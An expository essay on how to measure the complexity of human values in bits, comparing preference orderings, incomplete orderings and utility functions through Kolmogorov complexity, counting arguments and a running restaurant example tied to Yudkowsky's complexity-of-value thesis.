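# Measuring the complexity of human values as a preference ordering, a utility function, a reward function or a policy

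## What it means to say that human values are complex

In AI safety, the complexity of value is the thesis that no short set of rules captures what people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued for it in essays from 2007 onwards, and it became a common premise on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its measure of complexity comes from computer science, where the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. But "values" could mean a person's ranking of outcomes, numbers assigned to those outcomes, a reward for each step the person takes, or everything the person does, and there is no reason to expect these to have the same shortest program.

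### The claim and why size matters

Yudkowsky's fullest statement is *Complexity of value* on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. He imagines programmers who want an AI to do the right thing "without further looking at humans", meaning that it receives no more advice or data from people once it is built. He argues that the AI's preferences or utility function would then need to contain a large amount of data, and that any goal simple enough to write in a few lines would lead to bad results. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an older wiki page, gives a shorter version, in which human values have high Kolmogorov complexity and do not compress into a few simple rules.

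The claim covers only what Yudkowsky calls "non-meta" solutions. An AI that asks people when it is unsure, or that works out their wishes from a model of their minds, reaches human values indirectly, so a short program for such an AI would not refute him. He also excludes a tiny program that picks out human values by re-running entire evolutionary histories until something like humanity appears. That program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species on the way, so he limits the thesis to methods that developers could feasibly and acceptably use. Kolmogorov complexity in its standard form ignores running time, so such a program, if it exists, would make human values simple by that measure.

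Part of the evidence is a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky argues that shortening the list by treating items such as freedom as means to happiness works only for an agent with little power. A powerful agent that cared only about happiness would skip the freedom and produce a great many brains set to maximum happiness.

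He also argues from arithmetic that most strings of 1,000 bytes do not compress. Such a string has 8,000 bits, and only 2^7920 descriptions are exactly 990 bytes long, so at most one string in 2^80 (about 10^24) has a description of that length. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to arbitrarily chosen strings, and whether human values resemble such a string is the point in dispute. The case therefore seems to rest mostly on the list and the record of failed attempts to shorten it. This evidence is suggestive but gives no figure for the complexity of human values. The Arbital entry also concedes that nobody can definitely establish the claim without first settling on a well-specified account of what moral claims are about.

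Yudkowsky's argument that the size of a goal matters for AI risk starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. If good goals were about as short as "make diamonds", building a well-behaved AI might not be especially hard. If they are long, the information in them needs a source, such as code, training data or the AI's other knowledge. The LessWrong page concludes that a random advanced AI is very unlikely to pursue human values. For comparison, coin flips produce a particular n-bit program with probability 2^-n. Real AI systems aren't built by coin flips, so this calculation is little help in estimating their odds, but they still need a source for the information.

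Complexity is also separate from fragility, the thesis that losing a small part of the specification ruins the outcome. Losing a small part of a long specification could, in principle, make the outcome only slightly worse. Yudkowsky believes both theses, and much of the alarm in the arguments comes from combining them.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the measure independently in the 1960s. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that prints x and halts:

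K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of the first ten billion decimal digits of π. They look patternless, and a code that treats them as random needs more than three bits per digit. But a program that prints them needs only a formula for π and the number of digits.

Rankings, utility functions and policies are functions because each returns an answer for every case. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan et al., 2025) defines the complexity of a function f as the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. If no such program exists, the complexity is infinite. The program can be far shorter than a table of all the answers. For example, a few lines of code can add any two numbers, but a table of every sum would be infinitely long.

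The definition depends on U, and the invariance theorem limits how much. Take a second universal computer V. Anyone can turn a program for V into a program for U by putting an interpreter in front of it, which is a program that lets U run V's code. The interpreter has a fixed length whatever x is, and the same trick works in the other direction, so

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where c depends on the two computers and not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, work through the case of two programming languages, LISP and Java, where c is at most twice the combined length of a compiler in each direction.

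Bédard remarks that the constant may be large but stops mattering once strings are long enough. Human values, however, are one object of fixed size, so the constant may still matter. If a person's values took 1,000 bytes and the compiler took several thousand, the choice of language could affect the estimate more than the values themselves do. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) points out that, given any two strings, one can construct a universal computer that reverses which of them is more complex. The construction adds an exception to an ordinary computer, so that one very short program triggers the long program for a chosen string. An engineer could use the same method to build a computer on which human values have a one-bit description. The values would be no simpler, since their description would have moved into the machine. An estimator can guard against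 this by fixing an ordinary language beforehand, and should not read much into differences smaller than the size of an interpreter.

Another obstacle is that no program can compute K. Bédard's proof supposes that one could, in which case a second program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds some large number B. This second program would contain the first one, a little extra code and the number B, which takes about 2 log₂ B bits to write down. For large B this totals fewer than B bits, even though the string was chosen because it needs more than B. In practice, estimates therefore approach K from above. Any program that works sets an upper bound, and a shorter one would lower it. The complexity-of-value thesis asserts a lower bound, which is much harder to support. One short program that demonstrably worked would refute the thesis, whereas a long record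 of failures only makes it more plausible.

### What comes for free

Conditional complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x from the input y, not counting the length of y. It can exceed K(x) by at most a constant, because the program can ignore y, and it can be far smaller. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) applies this idea to AI models. Access to a trained model can only lower the complexity of performing a task to a given standard. The complexity without the model is at most the complexity with it plus the length of the model's encoding.

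The length of a description of human values could also depend on what the system already contains. A system with a detailed model of people might need only a short pointer to the part that represents what they want, while a system with no such model would need the whole description. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, illustrates the second case with a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user asks for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her clear. Each correction to the request leaves another unwanted way to satisfy it, and Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality.

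In a May 2024 note on the same essay, Yudkowsky stressed that his point was about what a superintelligence would have to want, and that he never meant it would be unable to understand or predict human values. He also classes an AI that models human minds as a "meta" solution, so his claim reads most naturally as one about K(values), or about K(values | y) for some y that does not describe people. A small value of K(values | a good model of people) would not contradict that claim, but it would bear on how hard the practical problem is, if someone could find the pointer and make the AI act on it.

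### Counting bits

A quicker way to get a number is to count the possible objects of a given kind and take the base-2 logarithm. If a restaurant offers 100 meals, there are 100! ways to rank them without ties. Since log₂(100!) is about 525, 525 bits are enough to specify any one ranking.

This is the description length of an arbitrary ranking. A customer who always prefers the cheaper meal also has one of the 100! rankings, but anyone with the price list can describe it with a single instruction to sort. Two lemmas in *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort* make the relation between K and the number of possibilities precise, up to small terms. Given a finite set A, any member can be described in at most log₂|A| bits plus a constant. For any whole number c, at least a fraction 1 − 2^-c of the members need more than log₂|A| − c bits, with the logarithm rounded down. With c = 10, over 99.9 percent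 of the rankings of 100 meals need more than 514 bits.

The size of the set therefore gives an upper limit on the complexity of every member and a good estimate for a typical one. A real person's tastes are probably not typical in this sense. Someone who loves chilli, for example, will tend to rank all the hot dishes near the top, and a shorter program can use that pattern to generate the ranking.

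Counting can also underestimate complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source with only two possible messages conveys at most one bit per message, even if each message is an enormously complex text. Similarly, an estimator who allows for only two candidate moralities can choose between them with one bit, but this count leaves out the information needed to describe the candidates.

### Four objects, one diner

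Suppose Mina eats out every evening and chooses between curry, pizza and soup. She prefers curry to pizza and pizza to soup. Her preference ordering is the relation that holds between two meals when she considers the first at least as good as the second. The ordering might be incomplete. If the menu gained a dish she couldn't compare with pizza, the two would be unranked, which is different from her liking them equally.

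A utility function assigns a number to each meal. If only the ranking matters, utilities of 10 for curry, 7 for pizza and 0 for soup are equivalent to 3, 2 and 1. The sizes of the gaps also matter when Mina chooses between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Suppose she can have either pizza for certain or a coin flip between curry and soup. With utilities of 10, 7 and 0, the flip has an expected utility of 5, so she takes the pizza. With 10, 3 and 0, she takes the flip, although the ranking is the same. Different sets of numbers can still represent the same choices between lotteries. If Mina doubles every utility and adds 3, she gets 23, 17 and 3, and all her choices between lotteries stay the same. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant is called a positive affine transformation.

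Reward functions are used when choices are made in sequence. A Markov decision process models an environment with states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward for each step. For Mina, the state could be last night's dinner, and the actions are her three possible orders. One night in ten, the kitchen runs out of curry and she gets soup instead. Her reward function might give 7 for pizza, 0 for soup and 10 for curry, but only 4 for curry on a second night in a row. To collect the largest total over a month, she should order pizza after a night of curry and curry otherwise, a pattern that her ranking of single meals does not capture.

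The fourth object is her policy, a rule for what she actually does in each situation. It includes the nights when Mina is tired and orders whatever is first on the menu, which happens to be soup. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. One planner always chooses the order with the highest expected total reward. Another does so when Mina is rested but takes the first item when she is tired. This division assigns her habits and errors to the planner, though her orders alone may not reveal whether she orders soup on tired nights by mistake or because she prefers it then.

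Writers on the complexity of value move between these objects, often within a page. The Arbital entry refers to an AI's "preferences or utility function". The LessWrong page refers to rules in one sentence and terminal values (things wanted for their own sake) in another. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* attributes a finite complexity to "all the judgments you would make", which seems closer to a policy for answering questions, including any mistaken answers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values as systematic preferences and holds that most of them are implicit, so that people rely on them without being aware of it. An estimator who accepts this has to infer Mina's ranking from what she orders, including on nights when she is tired, rather than simply ask her for it.

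### Five questions for any estimate

1. Which object is the estimate about? The choice can change a result as well as a number. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, met the same problem when they studied how short a fully faithful explanation of an AI system can be. The complexity of the probability rule behind the AI's environment, the obvious candidate, failed to capture the limit they were after. The average complexity of individual outputs given their inputs did capture it.

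2. Over which options? Mina's ranking of three meals costs under three bits by counting, because there are only six such rankings. Yudkowsky has in mind every path that the future could take. A short rule that sorts the menu correctly may fail badly on that larger domain.

3. Up to which equivalence? Someone who treats 10, 7, 0 and 23, 17, 3 as different utility functions pays for bits that affect no choice. A tolerance for error belongs here too. The Arbital version of the thesis asks only for a specification that achieves "enough" of the possible value, and an approximate specification may be much shorter than an exact one.

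4. Given what background knowledge? The price list made one ranking of 100 meals cheap. A dictionary, a physics textbook or a trained language model could do the same for other parts of human values, and an estimate is hard to interpret until its author states which of these came free.

5. By which measure? An author may report K itself, a ceiling on K from a program that someone has written, or a count of possibilities. Limits on running time give another variant, which Shaw and colleagues define and which would rule out the program that replays evolution. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) replaces the universal computer with a language model, and a program becomes a string of bits that fixes the model's random choices as it writes. Text that the model already finds likely then costs very little, so a conventional moral code could come out short by this measure and long by the standard one.

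## Encoding values as a preference ordering, complete or incomplete

An arbitrary preference ordering takes many more bits to specify if it may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and the difference grows with the number of outcomes. People's orderings are probably not arbitrary, though, and leaving a pair unranked sometimes reduces the number of bits needed.

### Complete orderings

Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". A complete ordering obeys two axioms:

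- Completeness: for any outcomes x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

When both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold, the two outcomes tie. When only x ≽ y holds, x is better. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring curry to pizza, pizza to soup and soup to curry. Under these axioms, we can list any finite set of outcomes from best to worst, with tied outcomes on the same line.

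Without ties, n outcomes have n! possible columns. For ten outcomes that is 3,628,800, so an arbitrary strict ranking costs 21.8 bits. To count the rankings that allow ties, W(n), choose the k outcomes that share first place and then rank the remaining n − k:

W(n) = Σ C(n, k) · W(n − k), summed over k from 1 to n, with W(0) = 1.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outcomes from n. Mina's three meals have 3·3 + 3·1 + 1·1 = 13 such rankings. Ten outcomes have 102,247,563, which matches entry *A000670* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and amounts to 26.6 bits. The entry also records that n · W(n − 1) / W(n) approaches the natural logarithm of 2, so on a long list, allowing ties adds only about half a bit per outcome.

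### What gaps add

Without the completeness axiom, a pair can be unranked, so that neither x ≽ y nor y ≽ x holds. Unlike ties, unranked pairs need not be transitive. If Mina ranks soup equal to both curry and pizza, transitivity implies that she ranks curry equal to pizza. If she can't rank soup against either of them, she can still prefer curry to pizza.

A partial order, as counted here, allows gaps but no ties. Three meals have 19 partial orders. Six are strict rankings. Another six place one meal above or below both of the others and leave those two unranked against each other. Six more rank a single pair and leave the third meal unranked against both, and the last leaves all three unranked. Ten outcomes have 6,611,065,248,783 partial orders, or 42.6 bits, which matches OEIS's *A001035*. An ordering that allows both ties and gaps takes slightly more bits. OEIS's *A000798* lists 8,977,053,873,043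 of these for ten outcomes, or 43.0 bits.

*The number of labeled partial orders and topologies on 19 points* (Ayala, 2026) extended the exact counts of incomplete orderings to 19 outcomes. The table gives the number of bits needed to specify an arbitrary ordering.

| What the ordering allows | 3 outcomes | 10 outcomes | 19 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ties nor gaps | 2.6 | 21.8 | 56.8 |
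| Ties only | 3.7 | 26.6 | 66.3 |
| Gaps only | 4.2 | 42.6 | 128.9 |
| Ties and gaps | 4.9 | 43.0 | 129.0 |

When preference orderings can be incomplete, also allowing ties adds relatively few orderings. With both gaps and ties allowed, about 94 percent of the possible orderings of 19 outcomes have no ties.

An ordering that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked takes more bits to specify than a complete one, and much of the difference comes from the shape of its diagram. One way to specify an ordering is to draw a diagram with blank places, then say which outcome goes in which place. A strict ranking has only one possible diagram, a single column, so all its bits go to filling the places. Rankings of n outcomes with ties allowed have 2^(n−1) possible diagrams, so choosing one adds at most n − 1 bits. For partial orders on 15 outcomes, Ayala gives 68,275,077,901,156 diagrams. Choosing one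 takes 46 bits, more than the 40 bits it takes to place the 15 outcomes.

### Why the difference keeps growing

The following construction proves that the difference grows without limit. We split an even number n of outcomes into a top half and a bottom half, which gives n/2 × n/2 = n²/4 pairs with one outcome from each half. For each of these pairs, we can freely choose whether the top outcome beats the bottom one or the two are unranked. We leave all pairs within a half unranked.

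Every set of choices produces a valid partial order. Transitivity could fail only if some outcome x were preferred to y and y were preferred to z. Then y would have to be in the bottom half, since x is preferred to it, and also in the top half, since it is preferred to z, but no outcome is in both halves. Different choices also produce different orders, so there are at least 2^(n²/4) partial orders, and specifying an arbitrary one takes at least n²/4 bits.

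A strict ranking of n outcomes takes log₂(n!) bits, which is never more than n log₂ n. For 20 outcomes, that is 61.1 bits, while the construction shows that a partial order takes at least 100. The true figure for a partial order is at least 128.9 bits, the figure for 19 outcomes, because any partial order on 19 outcomes becomes one on 20 if the extra outcome is left unranked against the others. For the restaurant with 100 meals, a partial order takes at least 2,500 bits and a strict ranking takes about 525. For 1,000 outcomes, the figures are at least 250,000 and about 8,530.

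The construction captures the main term of the exact count in bits, even though it ignores every partial order in which one outcome beats a second and the second beats a third. Kleitman and Rothschild (1970) proved in *The number of finite topologies* that the base-2 logarithm of the number of topologies on n elements is asymptotic to n²/4. Topologies on a finite set correspond one to one to orderings that allow ties and gaps, so the number of partial orders cannot grow faster than this. The formula is inaccurate for short lists. With 19 outcomes, it gives about 90 bits, well below the exact 128.9.

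These counts apply to an arbitrary partial order, and a later result makes it easier to picture one. According to Kleitman and Rothschild's *Asymptotic enumeration of partial orders on a finite set* (1975), the number of partial orders on n elements is, up to a factor that approaches 1,

Σ Σ C(n, i) · C(n − i, j) · (2^i − 1)^j · (2^j − 1)^(n−i−j),

summed over i from 1 to n and j from 1 to n − i. The formula puts i outcomes in one outer layer, j in the middle and the rest in the other outer layer. It then counts the ways to link each outcome in the middle to some of the first layer, and each outcome in the last layer to some of the middle. The number of possible links is j(n − j), which is largest when the middle layer holds half the outcomes, and this again gives n²/4.

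Almost every partial order on a large set has no more than three layers. Most people reading a long menu could easily name four dishes, each better than the next, and that alone would make their ordering unusual. The n²/4 figure is correct as a count, but it seems a bad estimate of the number of bits needed to encode a person's incomplete preferences.

### Incomplete orderings with short descriptions

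The incomplete ordering with the shortest program ranks no outcomes. The program returns "unranked" for every pair, so it is the same length for ten outcomes as for ten billion.

An ordering can also come from a few criteria. Suppose Mina considers one meal better than another only if it is both cheaper and healthier. For 100 meals, two arbitrary rankings take about 1,050 bits, and the rule for combining them adds little. That is less than half the minimum needed to encode an arbitrary partial order on 100 meals. If the price list and a nutrition table are already given, only the rule has to be encoded. To rank every pair, Mina would also need a rate of exchange between money and health, so in this case the complete ordering could easily take more bits than the incomplete one.

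Orderings like Mina's are very rare among partial orders. Two rankings of 100 meals can produce at most 2^1050 different orderings, which is less than one in 2^1450 of all partial orders on those meals. Erdős, Kierstead and Trotter (1991), in *The Dimension of Random Ordered Sets*, proved that almost every partial order on a large number n of outcomes takes slightly under n/4 rankings to express by unanimity. They also cite Hiraguchi's earlier result that n/2 rankings are always enough when there are at least four outcomes.

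The number of criteria needed to represent an ordering is not a reliable measure of its Kolmogorov complexity. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (Hack, 2023) examines a related idea, classifying orderings by how well one or several real-valued functions can capture them. An ordering with only two criteria can still require a long description if each criterion is a long ranking with no pattern. An ordering with many criteria can also have a short description. Suppose a menu has 50 plates, each with a different single ingredient, and 50 stews, each leaving out a different one of those 50 ingredients. A diner prefers one meal to another if it contains everything in the other and something more. This ordering needs 50 criteria, each a separate ranking of the meals, which is the most that any ordering of 100 outcomes can need, but it can be described in a few sentences.

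A complicated partial order can also have a simple completion, meaning a complete ranking that keeps all its preferences and fills in the gaps. In the construction with two halves, one completion lists the top half alphabetically and then the bottom half alphabetically. For 20 outcomes, specifying which ten are in the top half takes at most 17.5 bits, whereas the partial order typically takes about 100.

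The same method works for any partial order on a finite list of named outcomes. A program repeatedly picks the alphabetically first outcome that no remaining outcome beats, and writes it down next. The program has a fixed length, so

K(this completion) ≤ K(partial order) + c,

where c does not depend on the partial order. At least one completion is therefore about as cheap as the partial order or cheaper. Other completions may be much more expensive. Every strict ranking of 20 outcomes is a completion of the empty ordering, and most of those rankings cost around 61 bits.

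Whether a simple completion is good enough depends on its use. An AI that followed the alphabetical completion would respect every preference the person has. But where the person has no preference, it would treat alphabetical order as one, and might spend the person's money to get the dish whose name comes first.

The format used to write down an ordering can also add length that has nothing to do with values. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that a list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would be extremely space-inefficient and would give little help with new choices. This seems right about lists. Even for a strict ranking of 20 outcomes, a table of every pair takes 190 bits when 61.1 would be enough, because transitivity makes many of the entries redundant. But the length of the table doesn't show that the ordering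 is complex. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend more compact formats that allow an ordering to be incomplete, such as the conditional preference network, which stores rules like "white wine if the main course is fish".

### Do the gaps belong to a person's values?

Anyone estimating a person's values has to decide whether her failure to rank two outcomes reflects a gap in her values or a ranking she hasn't worked out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferential gap" for cases where a person neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

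Philosophers usually discuss such cases as incommensurability, but they don't all use the word to mean gaps in an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two other ways James Griffin uses it. In trumping, any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. In discontinuity, the weaker case, this is true only after a certain point, for example once there is enough of the second value. Trumping need not leave any pair unranked. If Mina always puts health first and looks at price only when two meals are equally healthy, she has a complete ordering with a very short rule. Discontinuity makes the rule longer because it must also state the threshold.

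The main argument that some unranked pairs are not ties is the small-improvement argument. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, sets out Ruth Chang's version, which compares artists. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to be the better artist, and that another composer is just like Mozart but slightly better. If Mozart and Michelangelo were equally good, this composer would have to be better than Michelangelo, since anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. Many people don't think the slight improvement would make the composer better than Michelangelo. If they are right, Mozart and Michelangelo were not equally good. This does not show that there is no ranking, because people could have the same reaction if they didn't know which artist was better, or if the word "better" was vague.

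The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that value has real gaps, where neither of two options is better and they are not equal either. On this view an estimator should encode the gaps, so the counts for partial orders apply, though some partial orders have short descriptions. Chang adds a fourth relation, "on a par", for options that are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. A full record would then need to distinguish pairs that are on a par from pairs that can't be compared at all. This takes up to one more bit per unranked pair, or up to 190 more bits for 20 outcomes.

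The economist Robert Aumann took a similar position in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. He doubted it even as a standard for rational people, since some choices may be too complex to judge and others may never come up. He developed a utility theory without it. Later work, including Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, represents incomplete preferences with sets of utility functions.

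In one of Aumann's examples, an incomplete preference ordering can take fewer bits to specify than a complete one, but only if the edges of the gap are rough. Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea. With the percentages reversed, he prefers the lottery. He won't name the exact point where his preference switches, so his ordering has a gap where he doesn't rank the two options. A complete ordering would have a switching point, which has 101 possible values to the nearest percentage point and takes 6.7 bits to specify. If he thinks only in quarters, the edges of his gap are two of five possible marks, which makes ten possibilities and takes 3.3 bits. If the edges are exact to the percentage point, there are 5,050 possibilities and the gap takes 12.3 bits.

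A common objection is that gaps in an ordering leave people open to exploitation. Suppose Mina prefers a large curry to a small one but can't rank either against pizza. She might swap the large curry for the pizza and then the pizza for the small curry, ending up with something worse than she started with. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she gave up earlier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue on grounds like these that rational agents need not have complete preferences. Mina does have to remember her earlier choices, which adds bits to her policy but doesn't change her ordering.

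Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have incomplete preferences. But it is hard to tell from behaviour whether a person who declines to rank two options has no ranking or is unsure of the one she has.

If every unranked pair reflects a person's ignorance of her own preferences, the object to encode is a complete ordering, and the gaps describe only what she has found out so far. A strict ranking of 20 outcomes takes 61.1 bits, and allowing ties adds a little. Suppose she knows that each of ten outcomes beats each of the other ten, and nothing else. Then 10! × 10! strict rankings fit what she knows, so up to 43.6 bits are still missing, and her knowledge accounts for the other 17.5. On this view, a person's values may take many bits to encode even if she can rank almost nothing.

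The philosopher and economist John Broome defends a third position. *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* distinguishes soft incommensurateness, which is vagueness, from hard incommensurateness, which is not. In a series of curries, each slightly better than the last, the worst might be worse than a particular pizza and the best better than it, with a doubtful zone in between. If the zone is hard, it is false that a curry in it is better than the pizza and false that it is worse. If the zone is soft, neither claim is definitely true or definitely false.

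Broome's case against hard zones relies on his "collapsing principle", which holds that if "the pizza is better" is false and "the curry is better" is not false, then the curry is better. If the upper edge of a hard zone were blurred, there would be a curry that is definitely not worse than the pizza, but for which it is neither true nor false that it is better. The principle implies that this curry is better, so it cannot be a borderline case. A hard zone would therefore need perfectly sharp edges, which seems implausible for a comparison like this. Critics reject the principle, partly because it appears to produce a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case. Rabinowicz also doubts that vagueness accounts for incommensurability.

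Accepting Broome's view would not automatically make values simpler to specify. A standard way to model vagueness is as a set of complete rankings, each of which makes "better" precise in one acceptable way. One outcome is definitely better than another if it ranks higher in all of them, and these definite comparisons form a partial order with the same range of complexity as before. The set can also hold information that the partial order loses. If the only vague matter is how much Mina cares about spice, each ranking might place either every curry above every pizza or every pizza above every curry. The partial order leaves all these pairs unranked and does not record that they must all be resolved the same way.

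An arbitrary set of rankings can take a very large number of bits to specify. The six strict rankings of three meals form 63 non-empty sets, so specifying one set takes 6.0 bits, compared with 4.2 for a partial order. For ten outcomes, an arbitrary set takes about 3.6 million bits. Mina's set takes almost no bits beyond those for her other preferences, because a program can produce it from one rule that leaves the importance of spice open.

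An estimator can avoid taking a side in this dispute by reporting two numbers, one for the comparisons the person definitely makes and one for a particular way of completing them. For someone with no definite preferences among 20 outcomes, the first is close to zero and the second can reach about 61 bits.

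## Encoding values as a utility function

If only the order of the utilities matters, the shortest utility function for a person's preferences takes about as many bits as the ranking it represents. A utility function that also has to rank lotteries usually takes more. For ten outcomes, an arbitrary ranking takes 21.8 bits, while arbitrary utilities rounded to the nearest hundredth take about 59.5.

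### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that expected utilities can rank lotteries whenever a person's preferences obey a few axioms. A standard version has three:

- Ordering: preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive.
- Independence: if lottery P is better than lottery Q, then a chance of P, with R otherwise, is better than the same chance of Q, with R otherwise. This holds for every lottery R and every chance above zero.
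- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some mixture of P and R is better than Q, and some other mixture of them is worse than Q.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

P ≽ Q exactly when E_P[u] ≥ E_Q[u].

Here E_P[u] is the expected utility of P, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The theorem also establishes that if u represents a person's preferences, another function u′ represents the same preferences if and only if it is a positive affine transformation of u, meaning that u′ = au + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

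Some short rules don't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Suppose Mina extends the health-first rule from the previous section to lotteries, comparing the chances of a healthy meal first and using price only to break ties. She prefers a cheap healthy meal to an expensive healthy one, and prefers both to an unhealthy one. But she would take the expensive healthy meal over any lottery with even a tiny chance of the unhealthy one. Her preferences over lotteries therefore violate continuity, and no single utility function represents them.

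### Finding a utility by bisection

The theorem gives a way to measure utilities. Of Mina's three meals, she likes curry most and soup least. The uniqueness clause lets us choose any two numbers for their utilities as long as curry gets the larger one, so we can set curry to 1 and soup to 0. To find the utility of pizza, we offer her a choice between pizza for certain and a lottery that gives curry with probability p and soup otherwise. The lottery has an expected utility of p, so she prefers the pizza if its utility is above p and the lottery if it is below.

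We start with p = 0.5. If she takes the pizza, its utility is between 0.5 and 1, so we next try 0.75. If she then takes the lottery, the utility is between 0.5 and 0.75, and we try 0.625. Each answer halves the interval. If the true utility is 0.7, seven answers narrow it down to between 0.695 and 0.703.

As Lopez-Wild explains in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, the axioms imply that exactly one probability makes her indifferent between the pizza and the lottery. This also accounts for the uniqueness clause. Every utility function that represents her preferences must satisfy

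u(pizza) = p · u(curry) + (1 − p) · u(soup)

with the same p. Once we have chosen numbers for curry and soup, her preferences fix all the others. Choosing two different numbers for curry and soup only stretches and shifts the scale.

Each of Mina's seven answers supplies at most one bit, and all of them are about lotteries. Questions that only compare guaranteed meals would never reveal whether her utility for pizza is 0.7 or 0.2.

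### Choosing the shortest utility function

Many utility functions represent the same preferences, so anyone estimating the complexity of a utility function has to say which one they are measuring. Suppose we multiply all of Mina's utilities by a random whole number r that is a million bits long. She would still make the same choices, but a program that produces the new utilities would need nearly a million bits. If it were much shorter, we could combine it with the short program for the old utilities and divide the new utility of curry by the old one. This would give us a short description of r, which is impossible because r has no short description.

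These extra bits say nothing about what Mina wants. A sensible estimate therefore uses the shortest member of the equivalence class:

K([u]) = min K(au + b), taken over all a > 0 and all b.

No program can find the exact minimum in general, because K is uncomputable. But for a finite list of outcomes that don't all tie, the version scaled from 0 to 1 is at most a constant number of bits longer than the shortest one. A short program can turn any utility function in the class into the 0-to-1 version by finding its lowest and highest values, subtracting the lowest from every utility and dividing by the difference. This program is the same for every utility function, so it adds only a fixed number of bits.

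### Ten outcomes at a precision of one hundredth

To count the utility functions on ten outcomes, we first name the best and the worst. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to do this, which takes 6.5 bits. Each of the other eight outcomes then gets one of the 99 values from 0.01 to 0.99, which takes 6.63 bits. The total is

6.5 + 8 × 6.63 ≈ 59.5 bits.

If the other eight could also round to 0 or 1, this would add less than a quarter of a bit.

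Most of these bits describe the gaps between the outcomes' utilities. If we leave out the functions that give two outcomes the same utility, the total falls to 59.1 bits. The order of the ten outcomes accounts for 21.8 of them, as it did for a strict ranking, and the gaps account for the other 37.3.

Rounding to hundredths puts each utility within 0.005 of its true value, so the expected utility of any lottery is also within 0.005 of its true value. The rounded function therefore ranks two lotteries correctly whenever their true expected utilities are more than 0.01 apart, but it may misrank closer pairs. Rounding to thousandths instead raises the total to about 86 bits. No finite number of bits is enough for arbitrary exact utilities, because an arbitrary real number has infinitely many digits, though a short program can specify some exact utilities, such as 1/3.

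How much precision is worth encoding depends partly on how consistent people are. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analysed data in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. When the same comparison came up again, they gave a different answer 6.9 percent of the time. If a person's answers to close comparisons vary like this, the later digits of her utilities may not reflect stable preferences.

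For ten outcomes, utilities take more bits than an incomplete ordering, which takes 42.6. For 19 outcomes, utilities take about 121 bits and an incomplete ordering takes 129. For 30, utilities take about 195 bits and an arbitrary incomplete ordering takes at least 225. Each extra outcome adds 6.63 bits to the utilities, plus a small amount for naming the best and worst outcomes, but the number of bits it adds to an incomplete ordering keeps rising.

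Long lists of outcomes need finer rounding. For 1,000 outcomes, utilities rounded to hundredths take about 6,640 bits, which is less than the 8,530 for a strict ranking. The total is lower because the outcomes share only 101 values, so some get the same utility and their order is lost. An estimator who compares the two figures should first check that the utilities are precise enough to keep the outcomes distinct.

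### Does writing preferences as numbers add anything?

For a finite list of outcomes, short, fixed pieces of code can convert a ranking into ordinal utilities and back. Given a program that compares any two outcomes, we can set each outcome's utility to the number of outcomes it ranks above. To recover the ranking, we compare the utilities.

With infinitely many outcomes, counting how many others an outcome beats no longer works as a utility function. Richter and Wong (1996), in *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, proved that a preference is still computable if and only if it has a computable utility function. The outcomes in their theorem are bundles of goods, such as 1.5 kilos of rice and 0.2 litres of oil, and the quantities can be any numbers that a program can calculate to any desired accuracy. They call a preference computable if a program, given any two bundles, can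 confirm that the first is better whenever it is. If the first is not better, the program may run forever.

Deriving preferences from utilities is easier than the reverse. A program calculates the utilities of two bundles more and more accurately until it confirms that the first is larger.

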